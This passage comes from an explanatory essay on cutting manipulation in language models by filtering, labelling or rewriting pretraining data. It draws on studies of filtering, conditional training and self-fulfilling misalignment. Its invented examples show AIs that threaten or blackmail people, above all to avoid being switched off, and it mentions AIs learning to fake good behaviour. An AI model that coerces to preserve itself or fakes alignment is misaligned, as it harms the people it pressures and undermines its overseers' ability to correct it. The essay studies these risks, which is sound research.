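# Changing pretraining data to make language models less manipulative

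## How language models learn manipulation from text, and where training can change it

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Most research on making assistants behave well concerns post-training. A smaller line of work, which dates mainly from 2023, concerns changing the pretraining text by leaving out, labeling, rewriting or adding documents.

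Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of giving them reasons, as when a caller invents a deadline or a parent uses guilt. It is common in novels, scam emails, sales scripts and forum quarrels. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion and contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers evidence that the other person is free to examine and reject. They count deception as a special case of manipulation but exclude coercion, because a threat restricts a person's options, whereas manipulation interferes with how the person weighs them. The distinction between coercion and manipulation matters less for training text, where threats are part of the problem too, because a blackmail letter and a guilt-tripping letter both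 show a writer getting something without offering reasons.

### Next-token prediction

Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the start of a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training nudges the network's parameters so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the quantity to maximise is

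log P(x) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

added up over all the documents. Every term concerns accuracy, and none records whether people would want a model to write the sentence in question. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, accordingly describe standard pretraining as imitation of internet text, falsehoods and offensive comments included.

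A small invented corpus shows how imitating text can produce manipulation. It has 1,000 passages in which one speaker wants something from another. That speaker is a person in 950 passages and an AI in the other 50, such as a ship's computer in a novel or a chatbot in a news story. In 20 of those 50, the AI is coercive, for example by threatening to leak someone's messages unless it gets its way. In the other 30, it asks, explains, or accepts a refusal. A perfect imitator of this corpus, writing the next line for an AI that wants something, would coerce 40% of the time.

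The arithmetic of training leads to the same number. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a coercive line, and treat each passage as having just two possible outcomes. The average loss on the AI passages, the quantity that training drives down, is

−[0.4 ln p + 0.6 ln(1 − p)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.4/p = 0.6/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = 0.4, where it is about 0.67. A model that coerced only 10% of the time would behave better, but its pretraining loss would be higher, at about 0.98. As p approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

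The 40% belongs to the context. Coercive AIs make up only 2% of the whole corpus, but that figure stops mattering once the text makes clear that the speaker is an AI. Further detail moves the rate again. Suppose that 15 of the 20 coercive passages come from a group of 20 stories in which someone is about to switch the AI off. The imitator then coerces 75% of the time in shutdown scenes and about 17% of the time elsewhere, and a test made up of calm requests would miss most of the trouble. (These rates also assume that the model samples from its own probabilities. Many products sample in a way that favours the likeliest continuations, which shifts them.)

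### Knowledge, ability and disposition

A model can learn different things from those 20 passages. It can gain knowledge, such as what blackmail is or how a scam email creates false urgency. It can gain the ability to write a threat that would work on a particular reader if someone asked for one. And it can gain a disposition, which is what it tends to do when nobody has asked for manipulation.

Researchers who test models usually write "propensity" for disposition and "capability" for ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A system can have an ability that it tends not to use. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system with strong communication skills that is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks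 because it has a low tendency to manipulate. They argue that capability and propensity need different mathematical models. More capability never hurts on a task, so the chance of success rises steadily with it. Too little of a propensity can be as bad as too much, so they model success as a hill-shaped curve, the product of a rising and a falling logistic function, with an acceptable band in between. This shape suits the general tendency to influence people. An assistant fails if it will not urge a user with chest pains to see a doctor, or if it invents a diagnosis to frighten the user into going.

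Akbulut and colleagues designed an experiment around this distinction. In one condition, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) tells the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, it gives the model a hidden goal and tells it not to deceive, but does not specify a technique. Manipulation in the first condition mostly reflects what the model can do on request, while manipulation in the second comes closer to reflecting its disposition. The experiment separately measures whether the human participants change their minds.

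Most proposals for changing the training text try to reduce a model's disposition to manipulate while preserving its knowledge of manipulation. An assistant needs that knowledge to recognise false urgency when helping a pensioner with a suspicious letter. But next-token prediction trains both together. An update that improves a model's prediction of blackmail letters adds to what it knows about them and makes it more likely to write one when the context fits. Deleting the letters removes some of the knowledge and some of the disposition. Labelling them is an attempt to keep the knowledge and break its link to the disposition.

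### The stages of training

The Olmo 3 models are useful for following the stages of training because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Before training starts, developers assemble the corpus, and they can change it in several ways. They can filter it, deleting whatever a classifier or word list flags, or rewrite manipulative passages. They can also keep everything and put a control token, a special symbol added to the vocabulary, before each segment to mark it as acceptable or not. This method is called conditional training, and after training, developers have the model generate text following the token that marks acceptable text. Finally, they can upsample some kind of text, raising its share of the corpus. For example, they can add conversations in which one person helps another honestly. The extra text often consists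 of synthetic documents, which another language model has written.

Pretraining comes next, and for Olmo 3 it covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a further 50 or 100 billion tokens trained the model to handle long documents. Midtraining is an attractive place to add text about honest help or well-behaved AIs because developers can repeat that one short stage on an existing model, whereas changing the pretraining corpus means starting from scratch. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, everything up to the end of the long-document stage took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors.

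Post-training took about nine. It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. Preference training followed, using pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Developers who leave the pretraining text alone do all their correcting during post-training.

The middle stage of this sequence, midtraining, is not clearly separate from fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data, the usual material of fine-tuning, into their midtraining mix, and the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists instruction-and-response text among the common ingredients. The term also has no settled meaning. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Because there is no standard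 definition, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) adopts a working definition of midtraining as any phase that comes between pretraining and post-training and uses an amount of data between theirs.

Synthetic documents make the boundary even harder to draw. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have proposed "model spec midtraining". After pretraining and before seeing any demonstrations, the model reads invented documents that discuss the written specification of how it should behave. Other Anthropic work calls training on this kind of text "synthetic document fine-tuning". Roger Dearnaley, in *Claude is now alignment pretrained* (2026), thinks one could equally call such training the end of midtraining or the first step of post-training, depending on how many documents there are and how much each one adjusts the model.

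A habit that a model has before post-training does not necessarily come from the web. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) finds that models usually give way to a user's opinion or pushback before post-training begins, but by then a model may already have been trained on many assistant-style transcripts. Tracing a habit to its source requires knowing what was in the midtraining mix, which few developers publish.

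### The character a model plays

A pretrained model can act as a rough assistant without any post-training if a developer writes the opening of a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant and has the model predict the assistant's next turn. The reply depends on how the model predicts that character would behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds a general account on this. It argues that a model must represent the people in stories and conversations to predict them well. In one of its examples, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. On this account, pretraining produces a large repertoire of such characters, and post-training selects and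 refines one of them, the Assistant.

That selection starts from the alignment prior, which *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) defines as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a pretrained model draws from when it plays a given persona. In the invented corpus, considering only manipulation, the prior for "an AI" is 40% coercive and 60% non-coercive.

Text about AIs may matter more than text about people, because the model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues expect it to draw on the AIs in its training text, many of which, like HAL 9000 or the Terminator, are poor examples. There are also fewer AI passages, so each one has more effect. Adding one coercive passage to the 50 about AIs raises the AI rate from 40% to about 41.2%, while adding it to the 950 about humans raises the human rate by about a tenth of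 a point at most. Even text without dialogue can have this effect. A magazine feature about chatbots that pressure lonely customers affects the model's prediction of what a chatbot will say next, even if it quotes no chatbot.

LessWrong's topic page on *Alignment Pretraining*, from the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, describes a second way that text can teach manipulation, which is by giving the model knowledge of it. A model whose training data describes AIs faking good behaviour does not have to invent that strategy, because it can learn it from the text.

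Real models, though, keep no separate tallies for AIs and people. They generalise across speakers. Marks and colleagues point to evidence that a model uses the same internal features for a trait such as sycophancy whether a person in a document shows it or the Assistant does, and assistants occasionally write about "our ancestors" as if they had some. A crude way to allow for this is to give the AI passages a weight w and the human passages the rest:

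coercion rate ≈ w × (rate among AIs) + (1 − w) × (rate among people).

Suppose people coerce in 95 of their 950 passages, or 10%. With w = 1 the model is again a perfect imitator and coerces 40% of the time. With w = 0.5 it coerces 25% of the time, and if it ignored the kind of speaker it would coerce 115 times in 1,000, or 11.5%. Much of the disagreement over which text to change comes from different guesses about w. If w is close to 1, a developer can concentrate on a small amount of fiction, journalism and safety research. If w is small, the model learns more of its manipulation from text in which people manipulate each other, and there is far more of that text to change. I expect w to vary, since a prompt that emphasizes that the speaker is a machine should raise it and an intimate conversation should lower it.

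### From human preferences to self-fulfilling misalignment

Korbak and colleagues started this line of work in February 2023 by proposing to bring human preferences into pretraining itself, so that a model does not first learn bad habits and then have to unlearn them. Dearnaley's *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment* (2026) describes a lull of about two years in academic papers after that, but Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), mentions follow-up work from 2023 that put control tokens on a fraction of the pretraining data. Otherwise the idea appeared mostly in blog posts. Beren Millidge argued in May 2023 for removing alignment and machine-learning research from the training data, and a year later pointed to the possibilities of synthetic text on the scale of pretraining. Dearnaley suggested in January 2024 that people write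 fiction with AI role models.

By then the worry had begun to shift from offensive text in general to text about AI. In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave it its lasting name, self-fulfilling misalignment. This is the idea that models trained on the many texts about AIs deceiving people and seizing power come to behave that way. Turner calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice and colleagues posted a controlled test of the idea at the end of 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic described training Claude on documents about its constitution, the company's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably.

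Few of these experiments measured manipulation directly. Most used proxies, such as insults, leaked personal details or answers to multiple-choice questions about what an AI would do. A fall in any of these is only indirect evidence that guilt-tripping or false urgency has fallen too.

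## Removing manipulative text from the training data

Deleting manipulative passages is the simplest change a developer can make to a corpus. The argument for it is that a model cannot readily fall back on what it never learned, whereas most post-training safeguards teach a model to hold back something it still has. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that trains open models, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb. A user might talk that model out of every refusal and still get nothing useful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, add that removing a capability from a pretrained model is extremely hard. A few steps of fine-tuning on the unwanted subject undo the usual removal techniques, known as unlearning.

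The same reasoning seems to apply to manipulation. A developer can teach a model trained on thousands of blackmail letters not to write them, but an unusual prompt or later training can still bring out the pattern. A model trained without any such letters would have to work out blackmail on its own. The argument is weak on how hard that would be, because the best evidence for filtering comes from technical subjects such as biology and medicine.

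### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) aimed to build a model ignorant of the biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in, they used the harmless but related knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Their pipeline has the parts that almost any filter needs.

The filter starts with a list of about 6,000 key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A plain text search then checks the whole corpus for these terms, and any document with fewer than two of them stays in without further review. This step kept 91.58% of the pretraining documents and took almost no computation.

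The remaining documents can go to a classifier, here a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that a document deals with the unwanted subject. The word list may flag a health leaflet that mentions pathogens, for example, and the classifier can then clear it. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text.

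Deletion also shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text tends to be worse overall. Researchers therefore make up for the lost text, partly to compare filtered and unfiltered models fairly. In one version of their midtraining data, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with others that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific writing about the same. They also trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass over their data, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as the training.

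A developer must also choose whether to remove whole documents or single tokens. If a long novel contains one blackmail scene, filtering by document means either losing the whole novel or keeping the scene. Short passages matter too. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from English web pages that quoted occasional French sentences.

Their alternative is to score every token, and they tried two ways of handling the tokens the classifier flags. Under loss masking, the model still reads these tokens but gets no training signal from predicting them, because their terms are dropped from the sum for log P(x). Under removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something from reading the masked passages. For manipulation, this might even be an advantage. A model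 could read a blackmailer's letter and learn to predict the recipient's reply without being trained to write the letter, though nobody seems to have tried this.

### Results on weapons and medicine

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, identical except for the filtering. For the main pretraining corpus, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, the filtered models scored at chance, with no apparent net loss on subjects other than biology.

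The researchers then simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on papers about the removed subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still had less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. Post-training safeguards broke down more than ten times sooner. EleutherAI notes that filtering makes models resistant to this attack but not immune. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had the right documents.

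Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the missing information. Given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, so they could still use facts they hadn't learned in training. A system prompt that explains manipulative techniques, like the one Akbulut and colleagues used, would presumably work even on a model that had never read about false urgency.

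*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper reports this as a 33% drop because the questions were four-way multiple choice, where guessing scores 25%, and the margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model was of medium size and knew little about weapons to start with, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. Scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly.

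Chen and colleagues built several classifiers to find harmful documents and tested them on documents written by a language model. They graded them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a classifier both for catching harmful documents and for not flagging harmless ones. A large model working from written instructions scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so it checked only what the small one had flagged. Filtering with this pair slightly raised the weapons score instead of lowering it. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ from their test documents, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. If they are right, both problems are likely to be worse for manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, than for chemical weapons.

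Rathi and Radford used medicine as their stand-in and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their main measure is compute slowdown, which is how many times more computation a filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, against about 30 for removing documents. Both figures rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend when they removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which they attribute to unfiltered models improving faster with scale than filtered ones. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models did about as badly as guessing on two medical exams, got slightly worse at biology, and were otherwise unharmed.

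Rathi and Radford tested whether a model ignorant of a subject is harder to train to behave well when the subject comes up. They taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford argue that the token-filtered models did well because they only had to tell words they had trained on from words they had not. But these models cannot make finer distinctions within the removed subject, such as between neurology and infectious disease.

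### From knowledge to disposition

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their result carries over to behaviour. They examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered models. A prompt with a few bad examples could also make them behave badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for scientific facts because these are precise and a model learns them from a small subset of documents. Toxicity, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge, so they think there is no small subset to delete.

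Manipulation looks much more like toxicity than like biology, partly because it has no distinctive vocabulary. The biology word list worked because certain terms hardly occur outside the relevant papers, but "After everything I've done for you" has no unusual word in it. Without a word list to clear nine documents in ten, the classifier would have to read everything. If its computation grows in proportion, it would rise from 0.83% of the training computation to nearly 10%, though a first-stage classifier that uses less computation could reduce that. Some cases would still be unclear after reading. For instance, "Pay by Friday or you will lose the flat" is false urgency in a scam and good advice from a housing charity, and the text alone may not show which it is. People disagree about how well anyone can classify manipulation, but a filter for it will certainly start from worse labels than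 a filter for virology. Even in medicine, Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and filtering quickly became less effective when they deliberately added more errors.

Filtering out manipulation would also remove more useful text than filtering out weapons protocols, because manipulation is common in ordinary writing and often appears in the same paragraph as something worth keeping. Weapons protocols are rare, and few people would miss them.

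Even a perfect filter would leave a model with the social understanding it needs to work out how to manipulate people. A model that can sensibly continue Marks and colleagues' story of Linda and the lukewarm reference already has most of what it would need to mislead her. Maiwald and colleagues report something similar for proteins. In their larger models, filtering did less damage to predictions of how stable a viral protein is than to predictions of how well it functions, and they read this as a sign that knowledge from non-viral proteins carries over more readily to some tasks than to others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from filtered data, and whether filtering can limit capabilities closely intertwined with beneficial ones, as attacking computer systems is with defending them. Knowing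 how to make someone feel guilty is surely intertwined with knowing how to console them.

Some of the researchers who ran these experiments are more hopeful. Chen and colleagues suggest removing AI research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage, along with documents that encourage it. They expect that models might then be less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. Rathi and Radford suggest similar targets, including stories about misaligned AIs, and hypothesise that their results would extend to them. But their explanation of the refusal experiment suggests otherwise. They say that refusal training works differently for medicine than for toxicity because a model filtered for toxicity has still been trained on all the words, just not in a toxic context, and this is also true of a model filtered for guilt-tripping.

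There is still a good argument for filtering out manipulative text. A weapons filter has to withstand someone trying to extract the knowledge, but for an assistant that manipulates people unprompted, it may be enough to make manipulation a less likely continuation. Rathi and Radford note in their review of earlier work that models trained on less toxic text produce less of it. The failures that O'Brien and colleagues found came from fine-tuning or hostile prompts, and a developer who only wants to change what an assistant does by default does not need a filter that withstands those attacks. Filtering would do little to stop someone determined to build a manipulative model, because anyone can collect scam emails for free. Weapons material is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues think the scarcity of good documents may be the main obstacle for someone rebuilding weapons knowledge, and note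 that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### The invented corpus after filtering

The corpus of 1,000 passages from the previous section shows how much a filter could change the default. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the coercive passages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, 4 of the 20 coercive AI passages and 28.5 of the 30 other AI passages remain. The rate of coercion among AI passages falls from 40% to 4/32.5, or about 12%.

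The calculation is easier to carry from one context to another in terms of odds. If the classifier catches a share r of the coercive passages and flags a share f of the rest, then

odds of coercion after filtering = odds before × (1 − r)/(1 − f).

With these numbers the multiplier is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, whatever the context. A context that starts out bad therefore stays fairly bad.

| Passages in which the speaker is | Coercive before | Coercive after |
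|---|---|---|
| an AI, all scenes | 20 of 50 (40%) | 4 of 32.5 (12%) |
| an AI about to be switched off | 15 of 20 (75%) | 3 of 7.75 (39%) |
| an AI in any other scene | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 24.75 (4%) |
| a person | 95 of 950 (10%) | 19 of 831.25 (2%) |

In shutdown scenes the imitator still coerces more than a third of the time. To bring the overall AI rate down to 1% without raising the rate of false alarms, the classifier would have to catch about 98.6% of the coercive passages. Alternatively, the developer could lower the threshold. If the classifier then caught 95% of the coercive passages but also flagged 30% of the harmless ones, the AI rate would fall to 4.5%, and the developer would lose about 265 of the corpus's 885 harmless passages. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the developer sets the threshold low and trains a large enough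 model, although the more aggressive filters made their models worse across the board. What an assistant loses along with the filtered text is a separate question, and a serious one for manipulation.

These figures optimistically assume that the classifier misses passages at random. It would catch a ship's computer that threatens to open the airlock and miss one that tries to make the captain feel guilty by saying it had hoped for better. The four passages left would be the subtlest of the twenty, and a model trained on them would coerce less often but in ways harder to notice.

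Another assumption is that the model only counts examples. Filtering has cut the shutdown stories from 20 to about 8, so in such a scene the model will rely more on how people in its training data react when someone tries to get rid of them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) argue in *DETER* that filtering gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave in the removed domain, so its behaviour there depends on the remaining text. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they take one step that pushes the model away from predicting a sample of the removed medical text. This made medicine much harder to relearn than filtering alone did, with little loss of general ability, though biology suffered somewhat. The loss could be greater with manipulation, because pushing the model away from predicting a guilt trip also pushes it away from predicting ordinary family conversation.

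Adding text is the other way to give the model a signal. After adding documents about well-behaved AIs, Tice and colleagues found that also filtering out AI discourse brought only marginal gains.

### What developers filter now

Commercial developers filter their pretraining data but publish little about it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of duplicates, "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information for Beam, an open-weight model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection AI leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* mentions quality filtering, deduplication, safety filtering and steps to reduce personal information. For its earlier open-weight model, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous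 biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

None of these descriptions lists manipulation as a category, but developers probably remove some manipulative text anyway. According to its *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), OpenAI excludes websites known for spam, which is full of false urgency. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that the standard tools for extracting text from web pages also try to remove advertisements. These tools would not catch a sales pitch written as an article, or manipulation in a novel or a forum argument.

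Anthropic treats manipulation as a risk in its finished models. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of whether the model can run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. The card also mentions several methods for cleaning and filtering training data and names two, deduplication and classification.

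## Keeping the text but labelling or rewriting it

Deleting a blackmail letter from the corpus also removes an example that could teach the model what blackmail looks like. A developer can instead keep the letter and label it as unacceptable, or rewrite it to keep the information but remove the pressure on the reader. Both methods assume that a model can learn about manipulation without learning to manipulate, as long as the training text separates the two.

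There is a good argument for this assumption. Plain next-token training gives the model one probability for a coercive line in a given context, and that probability is both its prediction of the text and how often it will coerce. In the invented corpus the accurate probability was 40%, so a model that coerced less often had to predict the text less accurately. Labels remove this conflict. The model can accurately learn that passages with a bad label are nearly always coercive and that passages with a good label rarely are, and the developer can then generate text only under the good label. The model's predictions do not get worse, because the label carries information about what comes next.

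Labelling errors also do less harm than filtering errors. If a classifier wrongly flags a housing charity's warning about an eviction date, a filter deletes the warning, whereas a model trained on the labelled text still learns the facts in it. A developer can therefore set a strict threshold without shrinking the corpus. Labelling also trains the model on scam emails, which it may later have to recognise.

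Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research on toxic text to support the same view. It found that filtering out everything undesirable severely impaired models, and that less diverse training data can make them less robust and amplify social biases. Korbak and colleagues conclude that developers should leave the undesirable text in.

### How conditional training works

Conditional training splits each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A reward function R then scores each segment s, with higher scores for text that people would prefer. For toxicity, R(s) is minus a classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence is toxic. The developer picks a threshold t and puts a "good" control token before each segment with R(s) ≥ t and a "bad" one before every other segment.

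The training objective shows how little else changes. Plain pretraining, or maximum likelihood, maximises

L(x) = log P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

for each document x. Filtering maximises the same quantity but sets it to zero for bad documents:

L(x) = log P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) if the average of R(s₁), …, R(sₙ) is above t, and 0 otherwise.

Conditional training keeps every document and adds the control tokens c₁, …, cₙ to the text:

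L(x) = log P(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ).

By the chain rule of probability, this last expression splits into two sums:

L(x) = Σ log P(cᵢ | everything before cᵢ) + Σ log P(sᵢ | everything before cᵢ, and cᵢ).

The sum on the right trains the model to write a segment that matches its label. The sum on the left trains it to predict the label from the preceding text, and so to predict when a bad sentence is coming. Some methods use these predictions when generating text.

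To generate text, the developer starts with the good token and lets the model continue. For toxicity and personal data, Korbak and colleagues also set the probability of both control tokens to zero, so that the model could not switch into the bad mode partway through. They left about 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved general ability. They conjecture that ordinary text is unfamiliar to a model trained only on labelled text.

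Earlier work on controllable generation usually put one control code at the start of a document. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual segments worked substantially better. This matters for manipulation, which may take up only one scene of a long novel. They also set a strict threshold of t = 0 for personal data and code style, so any line with a single detected violation got the bad token.

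### Labels in the invented corpus

The classifier from the previous section catches 80% of the coercive passages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Suppose the developer uses it to label the corpus of 1,000 passages instead of filtering it. Of the 50 AI passages, on average 32.5 get the good token, including 4 coercive ones, and 17.5 get the bad token, including 16 coercive ones. A perfect imitator that generates after the good token therefore coerces about 12% of the time, the same rate as after filtering.

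Without a token, the imitator has to weigh the two modes by how common they are:

coercion rate = 0.65 × 12% + 0.35 × 91% = 40%.

This is the rate before labelling. Labelling does not change how the model predicts an AI will generally behave, and all of the improvement comes from choosing the good mode during generation.

| Passages in which the speaker is | No token | After the good token | After the bad token |
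|---|---|---|---|
| an AI, all scenes | 40% | 12% | 91% |
| an AI about to be switched off | 75% | 39% | 98% |
| an AI in any other scene | 17% | 4% | 76% |
| a person | 10% | 2% | 64% |

Labelling has an advantage over filtering when the developer lowers the classifier's threshold. At the stricter setting from the previous section, the filter deleted about 265 harmless passages to bring the AI rate down to 4.5%. Labelling reaches the same rate without deleting anything. The wrongly flagged passages still affect the model's style, though. If the classifier flags most urgent warnings, a model generating after the good token will be less likely to write one, even when a user with chest pains needs it.

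Real models may not keep the two modes as separate as the perfect imitator does. Let λ be the share of the model's behaviour after the good token that still follows the unlabelled text. Then, roughly,

coercion rate ≈ (1 − λ) × 12% + λ × 40%.

With λ = 0.25 the rate is about 19%. Filtering has no such leak because the model never trains on the deleted passages. The experiments on conditional training provide evidence about the size of λ, but only for behaviours other than manipulation.

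### The 2023 experiments

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They tried to discourage offensive language, leaks of personal data such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide. Automatic tools, such as a toxicity classifier trained on online comments, supplied the rewards. For each behaviour, they compared plain pretraining with five alternatives, including filtering and conditional training.

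The researchers then drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same tools. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the plain model and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained model, about 13 times lower. Filtering came first or second on every behaviour and beat conditional training on code style. But on personal data and code style, it also reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how far the model's predictions drifted from those of the much larger GPT-3.

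The conditionally trained models kept most of their capabilities. They were slightly better than the plain pretrained model at predicting the last word of a passage. On language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model scored 71.4 and the personal-data model 72.5, compared with 72.1 for the plain model. Conditional training did worse than plain pretraining on writing working programs. Filtering was the only alternative that closed this gap, and it did so on the more lenient of two measures. Samples from the conditionally trained models were also somewhat less varied.

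Another alternative, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of every token in a bad segment. It cut toxicity sharply but left the toxicity model very poor at predicting the last words of passages. The method in *DETER* would risk the same kind of side effect if used to reduce guilt trips.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the labels are needed from the start. They took the plain model after 50% or 90% of its training data and switched to training with feedback for the rest. On personal data, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, while the best late starters scored 0.0018 with the last half of the data and 0.0023 with the last tenth. Part of the gap may come from adding new tokens to a finished vocabulary. Performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the switch, which is about a third of the shorter run. However, even a tenth of the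 training data is far more than developers of the time usually used for fine-tuning.

In the last, adversarial test, a language model, InstructGPT, wrote incomplete sentences intended to provoke bad continuations. The researchers scored them by how well they worked, showed InstructGPT some of the best, and asked for more. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still did far better on toxicity and personal data. On personal data, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one. But every model's score was still getting worse, with no sign of levelling off. The most effective single prompt for leaking personal data worked better on the conditionally trained model (0.058) than on the plain one (0.036). In these tests the researchers put the good token before the attacker's prompt and blocked the bad token, so the attacker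 never controlled the label.

The three behaviours did not include manipulation. The toxicity score covers crude threats and insults, but a classifier trained on rude comments would presumably not flag a disappointed parent's quiet reproach. The result shows that a small model can learn from unwanted text without going on to write it, when a simple tool can identify that text. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for guilt-tripping, which is harder to label.

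The size of a pretraining corpus, at least, no longer looks like an obstacle to labelling it. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to write short critiques of the training data and put each critique in front of the text it described. They trained models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 18 trillion tokens, and reported up to 2.8 times better compute efficiency. Their critiques concern quality, and the main gains they report are in mathematics and code. But a developer who already pays to label the corpus for quality could add a judgement about manipulation at little extra cost.

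### Rewriting harmful text

Labelling leaves the harmful text unchanged, but Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had language models rewrite much of it. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and kept the higher score, to miss as little harmful text as possible. They then used the score to decide how to treat each text.

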